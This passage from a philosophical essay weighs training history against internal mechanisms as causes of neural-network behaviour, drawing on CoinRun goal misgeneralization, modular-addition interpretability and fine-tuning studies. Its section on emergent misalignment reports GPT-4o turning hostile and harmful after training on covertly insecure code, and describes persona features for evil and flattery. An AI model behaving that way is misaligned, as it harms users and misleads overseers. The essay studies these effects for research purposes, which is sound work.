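The equation is correct if it includes everything that acts at the time. "Weights" has to cover the network's design and the procedure for choosing among its outputs, and "input" has to cover standing instructions and any memory file. If the network is still learning, the equation holds only for the weights at that moment, since the next reward will change them. *Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between agents whose training has stopped, which only choose actions, and agents such as people, who act and learn at the same time.

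The worked example supports Buller's premise that the same outside condition can have different effects on different internal states. A reward of 1 moved each score by 0.5 the first time and by 0.27 the second, because the probabilities had changed in between.

What follows from the equation is less than Buller's reasoning suggests. In any chain of causes, a complete description of a later link screens off the earlier ones. The network chooses its button from the two final scores, so those scores screen off the weights and the picture:

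P(button | scores, weights, input) = P(button | scores)

If screened-off causes explained nothing, neither the weights nor the picture would explain why the agent pressed "right". We could cite only the scores, which hardly differ from the behaviour itself. Mechanistic interpretability would be a waste of effort, since it studies how the network arrived at its scores. An individualist could correctly reply that the weights are at least inside the network, but this reply relies on where the weights are rather than on screening off.

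The argument also holds fixed the very thing that a training history explains. In the hypothetical CoinRun experiment, 60 of the 100 agents learned M1 (press "right" for almost any picture), 36 learned M2 (find the wall) and 4 learned M3 (find the coin). If the researchers give every agent the same level, with the coin moved, the chance of running past it is:

P(behaviour | input, history) = sum of P(behaviour | mechanism, input) × P(mechanism | history)

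= 1 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.36 + 0 × 0.04 = 0.96

The training history appears only in the probability of each mechanism, as screening off requires, but changing the training recipe still lowers the total probability from 0.96 to 0.05. An explanation that cites the history therefore provides information about why the agent has this sort of mechanism and what would probably have happened with another recipe.

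Causal depth depends on this kind of variation. To ask whether the agent would still have run past the coin with a different seed, we have to let the weights change, whereas the equation holds them fixed. The screening-off claim and the claim that the recipe is the deeper cause can therefore both be true.

Even for prediction, training history is unnecessary only to someone who knows the weights and can work out what they do. Researchers often have the weights but know little about the mechanism. Suppose all 200 agents from the two recipes collect the coin when it is at the right-hand end, and a researcher knows only that a particular agent passed this test. The researcher should estimate about a 50% chance that the agent will run past a coin that has moved, since 101 of the 200 do. Learning which recipe produced the agent would change the estimate to 96% or 5%. The test result doesn't screen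 off the history, because networks with very different weights can pass the same test.

The argument does show that the individualist's advice to look inside the network and at its input is good for explaining and changing particular actions. If a frozen network presses "right" for one picture and "left" for another, its history is the same in both cases, so that history can't explain the difference. Nobody can change the network's past either, so changing what it does next requires changing its weights or its input.

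### Training and natural selection

Screening off still allows training to explain behaviour, but only if training is a cause of what the individual network does. Buller denies that natural selection causes what individuals do, so it matters how closely training resembles selection. Learning by reward is often compared to evolution. *What Darwin Got Wrong*, a contested book, treats B. F. Skinner's theory of learning and Darwin's theory as versions of the same idea, and argues that anyone who rejects Skinner's theory cannot consistently keep Darwin's. The comparison obscures whether the process changes the individual or only sorts a population.

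Gradient descent changes the network itself, shifting its weights a little at a time in the direction that improves the result. In the worked example, it raised the probability of "right" from 0.5 to 0.73 in one network, with no other networks involved. The birds that ate brown lizards, by contrast, didn't cause any green lizard's colour. Buller's main objection therefore doesn't apply to gradient descent.

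A defender of the objection could say that the sorting takes place among actions. The network presses buttons at random, and reward favours some presses over others, much as the birds favoured green lizards. This is partly right, because the reward can't have caused the press that earned it. But it did make the same network more likely to press "right" later. The lizards correspond to the actions, and none of them corresponds to the network, whose behaviour we want to explain.

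In Buller's account of evolution, mutation produces a change and selection only preserves it, whereas in training the reward helps produce the change. The reward would still do so if we counted the network as a new individual after every update, so that training became a line of parents and offspring.

Buller's claim that selection favours mechanisms rather than behaviours also applies less well to reinforcement learning. A gazelle that never meets a predator can inherit the disposition to leap and pass it on. But policy-gradient training rewards only actions the network takes, so a network that never presses "right" is never rewarded for it. The lasting result is a change in the weights, as Buller would expect. The reward helped to cause that change, so it is a distant cause of the behaviour that follows.

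Training is closer to what Buller calls development, and he accepts that development can be a structuring cause. *Two notions of a goal* similarly argues against relying on the comparison with evolution, because people learn most of their goals from feedback during their lives. This difference also weakens one of Turner's arguments, which is that evolution selected for the spread of genes without producing creatures that aim to spread their genes. His example shows that selecting for something does not guarantee an agent that aims at it, but it is poor evidence about how often reward training produces such an agent.

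Laboratories also select in Buller's sense. Suppose a laboratory trains ten networks, tests them and releases the one that users like best. The choice changes none of their weights, so each network would have the same dispositions whichever one the laboratory released. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* describes the corresponding view in biology, that selection may explain why a type of trait arises in a population but not why any particular individual has it.

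Suppose a laboratory discards every network that lacks some behaviour and trains again with a new seed. Network 18's own training explains why it behaves as it does, and the laboratory's policy is irrelevant to that question. But the policy is a very good explanation of why the network the laboratory releases, whichever one that may be, has the behaviour. The two questions are easy to confuse because companies give a product one name, and customers rarely know how many other networks the company trained.

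Choosing a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, works in the same way if training then stops. If training continues from the chosen copy, the choice becomes part of the later network's history. Suppose the laboratory goes back to checkpoint 40 because checkpoint 50 had begun to flatter users. The choice didn't produce checkpoint 40's weights, but it determined where the next updates started, and continuing from checkpoint 50 would have produced a different network.

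Neander's argument is stronger here than it was for organisms. Buller could hold the parent fixed because an organism with a different parent would arguably be a different organism. It is less natural to say that the laboratory's network would have been a different network if training had continued from another checkpoint. Someone who does say so can still deny that the choice of checkpoint explains that network's traits.

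Some methods combine sorting with training. A language model writes many answers to each question, a filter keeps the good ones, and further training makes the model more likely to write similar answers. The filter alone resembles selection, since it sorts existing answers without changing them. It also determines which answers the model is trained on, so it is a cause of the model's new weights.

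The policy-gradient rule shows how close this is to ordinary reward training. Give each answer that passes the filter a reward of 1 and every other answer a reward of 0. The discarded answers then change nothing, and each of the others changes the weights by

α × ∇ log π(answer | question)

When an answer earns a reward of 1, the policy-gradient step is the same step that would train the model to imitate that answer. So if the model wrote the answers with its current weights, filtering them and training on the ones that pass is a policy-gradient update with rewards of 0 and 1, apart from the size of the step. The two methods differ when the laboratory keeps training on old answers after the weights have changed, or takes the answers from another model. The filter is still a structuring cause in those cases, because it affected which answers changed the weights.

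The same filter can also operate after training. A system might have a frozen model write twenty answers and show the user only the one with the highest score. The answers users see can then be much more polite than the model's typical answer, even though the model hasn't changed. The filter explains why the user saw this answer rather than the other nineteen, while the model's weights and the question explain why the model wrote it.

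| Procedure | What it sorts | Does the sorting affect the acting network's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient training | Actions | Yes |
| Filtering answers, then training on them | Answers | Yes |
| Continuing from a chosen checkpoint | Saved copies | Yes, through the later updates |
| Releasing the best of several finished networks | Networks | No |
| Showing the best of several answers | Answers | No |

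A modern system may have gone through all five kinds of selection, so "it was selected for this" is too vague to count as a wide explanation of its behaviour. If the selection affected the weights, it helped shape the network. Otherwise, it explains only why a particular network or answer reached the user.

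## What experiments on trained networks show about depth

The 100 CoinRun agents and the shares that learned each mechanism were hypothetical. To study depth in real networks, researchers can retrain a network with one thing changed, or change the internals of a network that is already trained. Retraining shows how often the same behaviour comes about through a different mechanism. Changing the internals shows whether the behaviour depends on the mechanism that researchers think they have found. These experiments were not designed to measure causal depth, so their results need some interpretation.

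### Sums on a clock face

Modular addition is addition that goes back to zero at a fixed number, as a clock does at 12. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Small networks can learn this task perfectly, and it is simple enough that researchers can work out much of what the networks compute.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and described two methods that the networks seemed to use. Both methods place each number at a point on a circle. On a clock face with 12 numbers, each number is 30° further round than the one before. The *clock algorithm*, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the angles:

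1. The number 10 is at 300° and the number 3 is at 90°.
2. 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same position as 30°.
3. The number at 30° is 1, so the answer is 1.

A network stores each point as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so 10 is (0.50, −0.87) and 3 is (0, 1). Multiplying these coordinates gives the position of the sum:

cos(300° + 90°) = 0.50 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(300° + 90°) = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.50

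The point (0.87, 0.50) is at 30°. The network then scores each possible answer c to the sum a + b by how close it is to that point:

score of c = cos(30° × (a + b − c))

The score is 1 for the answer 1, 0.87 for its neighbours 0 and 2, and −1 for 7, which is on the opposite side of the clock.

The *pizza algorithm* averages the two points instead. The average of (0.50, −0.87) and (0, 1) is about (0.25, 0.07), which is inside the circle in the direction of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. This method needs no multiplication of one input by the other, but it has a weakness. When the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre and the score is weak:

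score of c = |cos(30° × (a − b)/2)| × cos(30° × (a + b − c))

The correct answer scores 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, which has the same answer modulo 12. For 7 + 1, every answer scores 0 because 7 and 1 are opposite each other on the circle. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

Zhong and colleagues compared two designs of transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer's *attention* sets how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. In one design, they fixed the attention so that both numbers always counted equally, and in the other, the network learned it. When they isolated single circles in a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's output scores and the clock formula for about 75%. In a network with learned attention,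 the correct answer's score depended much less on the distance between the two numbers than it did with fixed attention.

The researchers then blended the designs in different proportions. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch.

Suppose a network with learned attention answers 1 to 10 + 3 modulo 12. One explanation is that training on modular addition led it to give correct sums, and another is that it uses the clock algorithm. With fixed attention, training could still have produced the correct answer, but through the pizza algorithm. Training is therefore the deeper cause over this range of designs. The plots of Zhong and colleagues include only runs that reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums, so they show how successful networks divide between the two algorithms but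 not how often training succeeds. They therefore provide no figure comparable to the 96 in 100 for the CoinRun agents.

The result is different when the behaviour to explain is a network's greater confidence about 0 + 1 than about 10 + 3. Training on modular addition doesn't explain this pattern, since networks without it also trained on modular addition. The pizza algorithm does explain it, and so does the fixed attention. Either side could cite the fixed attention, because it is part of both the training recipe and the finished network.

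### One algorithm or two

A defender of narrow explanations could look for something the clock and pizza networks share, just as M1 and M2 both steer to the end of the level regardless of the coin. This is close to what interpretability researchers call the *universality hypothesis*, that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar internal features and computations.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested it on a broader family of tasks that includes modular addition. In their main experiment, networks learned to combine two shuffles of five objects into the single shuffle that has the same result. There are 120 possible shuffles. Mathematicians can write each one as a *matrix*, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. There are several basic systems for doing this. The simplest, "sign", uses only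 1 and −1, to record whether a shuffle amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps. Another, "standard", uses four-by-four grids.

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their seeds. The networks most often used two systems, typically sign and standard, but some used other systems or more than two, and none used the six-dimensional one. They also studied seven tasks of this family with two network designs and four seeds each. They concluded that all the networks multiplied matrices, which they call weak universality, but that the choice of matrices was partly arbitrary, which counts against strong universality.

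On these results, the narrow explanation "it multiplies matrices" is a deeper cause of a correct answer across seeds than another narrow one, "it uses the sign and standard systems". Later work cast doubt on the matrix explanation, though the claim that these networks trained on shuffles was never in doubt. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers examined networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found that they instead sorted the shuffles into classes. A narrow explanation can therefore count as deep if its account of the mechanism is accepted, even though that account is wrong.

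McCracken and colleagues propose that the clock and pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 meets both. On their account, networks do something similar but less exact. Each group of neurons is active for a band of answers that are close together on one of the circles, and the network outputs the answer that best fits all the bands.

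For this to work with numbers up to n, the number of different circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues found that pattern in the simple feedforward networks they trained and in both kinds of transformer. In networks with one to four layers, they could replace the neurons with fitted sine waves and usually keep the accuracy. The transformers' later layers needed a more complicated formula than their first layer, so the networks share a general method but not every step.

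In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks and concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They also examined groups of neurons that shared a circle in one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons in the first hidden layer formed a flat disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

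This weakens the original evidence for two algorithms but doesn't quite remove it. Zhong and colleagues measured how independent the correct answer's score was of the distance between the inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network. Two networks can have the same geometry in their first hidden layer and still differ in their outputs, so whether they use "the same algorithm" depends on how much of the computation that phrase covers.

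A single description can also be more detailed in some parts than in others. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by listing a layer's outputs for every possible input, and so treated that layer as a black box. An explanation of how the layer doubles the angle would need more detail and would probably hold for fewer networks.

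Many networks may lie outside the dispute. In Zhong and colleagues' study of modular addition, only 34% of one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest placed the numbers on lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those networks for later work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, including this one.

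For networks with circles, the abstract algorithm seems about as deep an explanation as training on modular addition, since both lead to the correct answer across designs and seeds. The algorithm also better explains how the network adds. Training is the deeper explanation across the wider range that includes networks without circles, unless the same algorithm also explains those.

### Errors that follow from next-word training

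A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text, which is called autoregression. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used this fact to predict where such models would go wrong. They reasoned that a model trained to predict Internet text should do better when the task, the correct answer or the input is common in that text, even if the task has a single correct answer and probability ought to be irrelevant.

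One study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. In one, the model had to decode a message by moving each letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. Moving letters by 13 places is over 100 times more common in Internet text than moving them by 12, though neither is harder. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not having been planned from the beginning when the shift was 13, but it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" to the same problem with a shift of 12.

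Other results for GPT-4 followed the same pattern:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, common case | Accuracy, rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the version of Pig Latin is | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

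McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected errors, so these percentages are not typical of GPT-4's performance. The differences between the percentages matter more, and the researchers predicted the direction of those differences from a wide explanation, without looking inside the models.

McCoy and colleagues compare their approach to one in biology. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, related birds that depend much less on stored seeds. The scrub jays give biologists a comparison that McCoy and colleagues lacked, because both of their models had learned to predict text. Their study therefore shows that the pattern accompanies next-word training, but not that the pattern would be absent without such training. Both models had also gone through later training on instructions, which the researchers did not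 analyse.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, comes closer to such a comparison. It tested o1, which OpenAI had also trained specifically to reason. o1 did substantially better on many of the tasks but showed the same qualitative patterns. According to the paper, o1's training probably still included next-word prediction, so the supposed cause was probably still present. A model trained equally often on shifts of 12 and 13 would be a more direct test. All three models are now old, so the results do not establish how large the effect is in current ones.

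The wide explanation works well here because the behaviour is a pattern across models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o1 have different weights and may well favour common text through different mechanisms. If so, next-word training is a deeper explanation than any one mechanism over a range of language models. If all three share a mechanism, a narrow explanation could be just as deep, as with the networks that add.

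However, "next-word prediction" alone is too general to explain the cipher result. A model trained in the same way on texts full of 12-place ciphers would presumably do better on those, so the explanation has to include what was common in the training text. Even this more specific explanation doesn't explain why GPT-4 wrote about the apocalypse rather than something else. For that, we would need the details of the model's computation.

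### A hundred copies of BERT

Models that share an objective can still differ in size, design and data, so a stricter test of a training recipe keeps all of these fixed and changes only the random seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) did this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* with 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google. They started each copy from the same weights and *fine-tuned* it, or trained it further on a narrower task. The seed determined the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small added layer that gave the answer.

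The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then used a harder test, which included pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The first does not imply the second, but a model that relies only on shared words will predict that it does. On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

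| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | 84.8% | 1.2 points |
| Swapped subject and object | 0.0% | 66.2% | 66.2 points |

The recipe is a deep cause of a copy's score on the standard test, because every seed led to nearly the same score. It is a shallow cause of one copy's 66% score on the swapped sentences, because another copy trained with the same recipe scored zero. So even when only the seed varies, a recipe can be a deep cause of one behaviour and a shallow cause of another, and you can't tell from good scores on the standard test which behaviours it causes deeply.

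In the comparison of 50 networks by Chughtai and colleagues, networks with different seeds learned the task but developed different internal systems. With the copies of BERT, the seed changed what the model did on sentences unlike most of its training examples. A wide explanation can fully account for this difference by citing the initial weights and the order of the examples, which is also part of the training history. But knowing each copy's seed does not explain why one succeeds and another fails. A narrow explanation might, for example by showing that only one copy's answer depends on word order.

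D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in other fields, including image recognition and medical imaging. They call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the usual kind. Such models can behave very differently when conditions change, for instance when the images are blurred, because training selected for good performance on the usual data, which doesn't determine how a model behaves in other conditions.

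Seeds do not always matter this much. PolyPythias, a 2025 project, trained language models of five sizes with nine new seeds for each, from scratch instead of by fine-tuning. Learning was generally consistent across the seeds, though a few runs were unusual. The largest of these models had 410 million weights, which is small for a language model today, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models. Few organisations could afford to train those 100 times, so the range of variation that most clearly measures a recipe's depth is also the most expensive to test on them.

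### Changing the inside and keeping the history

Altering a finished network doesn't change its training history, so any change in its behaviour must come from the alteration. Chughtai and colleagues took one of their networks and removed the part of its output scores that the "standard" system predicted. The network's *loss*, a measure of its error, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.23, worse than the roughly 4.8 expected from random guessing. When they instead kept only the part that the sign and standard systems predicted, the loss fell to 70% below its original value. Those two systems were therefore carrying out the task, and the rest of the output scores was mostly noise.

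Several experiments on language models apply the same approach to behaviour that matters outside the laboratory. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaw. On a selection of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports such answers in as many as 50% of cases.

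In a comparison set of examples, the assistant also wrote insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as a class on security. Training on these examples produced hardly any misalignment. "It was trained on insecure code" is therefore too general an explanation. The misalignment seems to have resulted from training on examples in which the assistant harmed a user who had not asked for insecure code.

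Two studies from 2025 looked for the internal cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many simpler patterns. One pattern, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, was closely linked to the misaligned answers. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's behaviour.

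In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues started from named character traits, including evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. For each trait, they took a model's average internal activity when it showed the trait and subtracted the average when it did not. They called the resulting direction a *persona vector*. Fine-tuning that made a model show more of a trait tended to move its activity along that trait's vector. Subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned model's activity reduced the trait.

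These experiments are good evidence that the internal patterns help cause the behaviour. By the definition of causal depth, the training history is shallow for this range of variation, because the behaviour changed while the history stayed the same. But the test is biased against the history, since any cause that works through an intermediate step will look shallow if we are allowed to remove that step. For example, cutting a doorbell's wire stops the ring, whatever the electrician did earlier.

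A better comparison changes the training data. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction for misalignment from one fine-tuned model and used it to suppress misaligned answers in models fine-tuned on different harmful data. When a model trained on bad medical advice gives a hostile answer to an unrelated question, the same direction might well have led to a similar answer if the model had been trained on other harmful data. If so, the direction is a deeper cause of the answer than the medical advice is, over a range of training sets.

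Here several histories lead to the behaviour through what seems to be one mechanism, whereas in the CoinRun example one recipe led to it through several. A defender of the wide explanation can cite what the histories have in common, such as an assistant that gives covertly harmful answers, just as the defender of M1 did. That explanation might be as deep as one that cites the internal direction. It would also explain why the direction became active so often in the fine-tuned models, while the direction better explains how the effects of one kind of training spread to so many topics.

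### Whether a mechanism holds on other inputs

Each of these narrow explanations relies on a mechanism that researchers identified using some set of inputs. Each explanation is deep over a wider range of inputs only if the network uses the same mechanism there. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) offers a precise account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm.

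Their main example is a task from psychology in which a person or a network sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the same relation holds in both. A pair of squares and a pair of stars match because the objects within each pair are identical. A square with a circle and a moon with a star also match because the objects within each pair are different. One possible algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are identical, then compares the two results.

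Giving the right answers does not show that a network uses this algorithm, since a memorised list would also give them. *Causal abstraction* requires the network and the algorithm to respond in matching ways when someone changes their intermediate steps. In symbols,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network, and ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm. Running the network or the algorithm gives a full set of values, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The equation has to hold for every change in the chosen set.

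For example, suppose a network receives two squares, followed by a moon and a star, so the correct answer is "no match". Researchers then run the network on an input that ends with two stars, copy the activity that is supposed to record "the second pair is identical", and insert it into the first run. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change to "match" even though the moon and star are still in its input.

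Geiger had found in earlier work that a trained network passed tests of this kind only after researchers rotated the space of its units' activity, so that each step of the algorithm corresponded to a direction across many units. The network did not pass when they treated groups of individual units as the steps. Persona vectors are also directions across many units. Such translations between a network's activity and an algorithm's steps let researchers find mechanisms that are spread over many units. But Geiger and colleagues warn that allowing any translation, however complicated, risks finding algorithms and representations almost everywhere.

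A translation that works on one set of inputs can also fail on another. Suppose a network matches the three-step algorithm except that it treats one pair of different objects as identical. Strictly speaking, the network implements a more complicated algorithm that includes this exception, not the three-step one. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, perhaps because simpler algorithms tend to predict better, and that the exception could then count as an error.

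The complicated algorithm fits every input the researchers have tried, but it was made to fit them. The simple algorithm is wrong about one of those inputs but may be right about many untried ones. Which algorithm gives the deeper cause depends on what the network does with the untried inputs, so more tests on the old ones won't settle it.

In modular addition, researchers can avoid the problem by testing every input, since there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers modulo 59. When Zhong and colleagues kept just one circle in their pizza network, the network was right on 32.8% of all pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the numbers. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. Someone who had tested only the pairs on which that one circle worked could have mistaken it for the whole mechanism.

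Researchers can't test a language model on every question a user might ask. Tests on a set of questions can show that a persona feature affects the answers to those questions, and if the set is varied, the feature is more likely to matter elsewhere too. But these tests can't rule out that a different mechanism produces similar answers in situations the researchers didn't test.

Even many tests can fail to distinguish between two explanations if the inputs are too alike. Copying activity from one original CoinRun level to another could not have shown whether the agent was using the position of the coin or the wall.

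## Where the comparison fails when context varies

A claim about causal depth needs a range of variation, and for the 100 hypothetical CoinRun agents that range was a set of seeds. Across seeds, the original training recipe was a deeper cause of running past the coin than M1, the mechanism that outputs "right" for almost any picture. But the agents all faced the same kind of test level, and the ranking can change when the same agents face a different kind.

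### Hiding the wall

Suppose the laboratory redraws the test levels so that the wall at the right-hand end looks like open sky, but leaves the coin in the middle. The 60 agents with M1 still run past the coin. The 36 with M2 steer by the wall, so they now wander near the start. The four with M3 collect the coin. In the earlier test, five agents from the changed recipe, which scattered the coins, had also run past the coin. Suppose all five have M1 and still run past it, and the other 95 still do not.

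| | Visible wall | Hidden wall |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with M1 that run past the coin | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Agents with M2 that run past the coin | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Agents with M3 that run past the coin | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| All agents from the original recipe | 96 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Difference the recipe makes | 0.96 − 0.05 = 0.91 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 |
| Difference M1 makes | 1.00 − 0.90 = 0.10 | 1.00 − 0.00 = 1.00 |

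The recipe makes the larger difference when the agents can see the wall, and M1 makes the larger difference when they can't. If we count only the share of seeds that lead to the behaviour, the two tie when the agents can't see the wall. Both then lead to the behaviour in 60 runs, because every run past the coin involves M1. When the agents can see the wall, the figures are 96 for the recipe and 60 for M1. The recipe loses its lead on either measure, although nobody retrained or altered the agents. A cause's depth therefore depends partly on the circumstances in which we imagine the behaviour coming about.

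Hiding the wall also weakens a narrow explanation that had seemed as deep as the recipe. This explanation is that, in both M1 and M2, no information about the coin reaches the choice of button. That was enough to send all 96 agents past the coin, but in the new levels it is enough for only 60.

In practice, an agent might meet both kinds of level. If q is the share of levels with a hidden wall, the differences become:

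Recipe: 0.91 − 0.36q

M1: 0.10 + 0.90q

The recipe and M1 make an equal difference when q, the share of levels with a hidden wall, is about 0.64. The recipe makes the larger difference below that value, and M1 does above it.

Counting all seeds equally was reasonable because no seed is more like the actual one than another. But the laboratory could weight levels by how often players will meet them, count each kind of level once, or give most weight to those where missing the coin does the most harm. Weslake allows that there can be pragmatic or contextual reasons to value one range of background conditions over another. That seems right, but such reasons come from outside the account of depth.

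The range could also include networks with other histories. An agent that learned M3 from the changed recipe collects the coin. If an engineer replaces its weights with those of an agent with M1, it will run past the coin, and its own training on scattered coins will no longer affect what it does. A defender of the wide explanation can still cite the original recipe as a distant cause if the new weights came from an agent trained with it. But if the engineer copies M1 from one of the five agents that learned it from the changed recipe, the behaviour will be the same and the original recipe will have played no part in it.

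Like other tests that alter a finished network, this comparison is biased towards the mechanism. The comparison across seeds had the opposite bias because it held the recipe fixed and let the mechanism vary.

### Ranges that overlap

Putting all these circumstances into one range doesn't always produce a ranking. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, note that two causal generalisations are easy to compare when one holds in every circumstance where the other does, and in others too. If the two sets only partly overlap, the comparison is harder, and may even be impossible without a way to measure how many circumstances there are and how much each one matters.

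The CoinRun agents can give any of these results:

| Agents and levels in the range | Run past the coin because of the original recipe | Run past the coin because of M1 | Which holds more widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe, visible wall | 96 | 60, all among the 96 | The recipe |
| Both recipes, visible wall | 96 | 65, of which 60 are among the 96 | Neither |
| Both recipes, hidden wall | 60 | 65, including all 60 | M1 |

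In the middle row, the recipe accounts for 36 agents that lack M1, and M1 accounts for five agents that the recipe did not produce. The totals, 96 for the recipe and 65 for M1, depend on how many agents the laboratory happened to make, so they don't show that the recipe is deeper. If an engineer copied M1 from those five agents into 50 more networks, M1's total would rise to 115 without any change in how either cause works. Weslake's own conditions for abstraction also fail to rank the recipe and M1. Weslake credits an anonymous referee with the point that the problem is to justify a measure, not to define one. Counting agents is a well-defined measure, but we have no good reason to use it here.

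The bottom row has the same structure as a medical example from Blanchard and colleagues. Pregnancy can cause thrombosis (a blood clot), which can cause a pulmonary embolism (a blockage in the lungs). In the example, pregnancy causes embolisms only through thrombosis, but smoking or birth control pills can also cause thrombosis. "Thrombosis causes embolisms" therefore holds in more circumstances than "pregnancy causes embolisms". For the same reason, the later link in a causal chain typically holds more widely.

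A network's mechanism comes after its training, so this argument seems to favour narrow explanations every time. The original recipe is an exception only because it can lead to the behaviour through M2 as well as M1. Hiding the wall stops M2 from producing the behaviour, so the recipe is then in the same position as pregnancy. Whether a training recipe holds more widely than a mechanism therefore depends partly on how many of the mechanisms it can lead to still produce the behaviour in the deployment context.

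### One movement, two descriptions

When the laboratory hid the wall, we were still explaining the same behaviour, running past the coin. Other changes of context change the behaviour we have to explain. Suppose the same mechanism, M1, makes an agent press "right" 200 times in each of two levels that differ only in where the coin is. If the coin is at the end, we are likely to say that the agent was seeking it. If the coin is in the middle, we will say that the agent ignored it.

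We could describe the behaviour the same way in both levels. M1 doesn't produce "running past the coin" when the coin is at the end, because there is nothing to run past. M1 does produce "running right" in both levels, but in the original levels all 200 agents from the two recipes run right and collect the coin. Neither the recipe nor M1 makes a difference to whether an agent runs right there, since the probability is 1.00 with or without each of them. The choice of description therefore affects which contexts can sensibly belong to the range.

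*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* offers a formal way to choose between descriptions. It treats each possible goal as a hypothesis about the path the agent took:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × η(R)

Here τ is the path and R is a candidate reward rule, such as "get the coin". The prior η(R) is how probable that goal seemed beforehand, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take this path. Suppose we begin by giving "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" a probability of 0.5 each. In an original level, both goals lead to the same path, so both probabilities stay at 0.5. In a level with the coin in the middle, suppose the observed path has a probability of 0.90 for an agent that wants to reach the end and 0.05 for one that wants the coin. The probability of "reach the right-hand end" is then:

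(0.90 × 0.5) / (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95

This is a conclusion about which goal best describes the path. It does not reveal whether M1 or M2 produced it.

The wrong description can also make a result look better than it is. Researchers trained an agent on *CoinRun* with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. The researchers thought the remaining 3.63 percentage points could plausibly come from learning to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends. The agent may therefore never have been seeking the coin, even in the levels where it collected it. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

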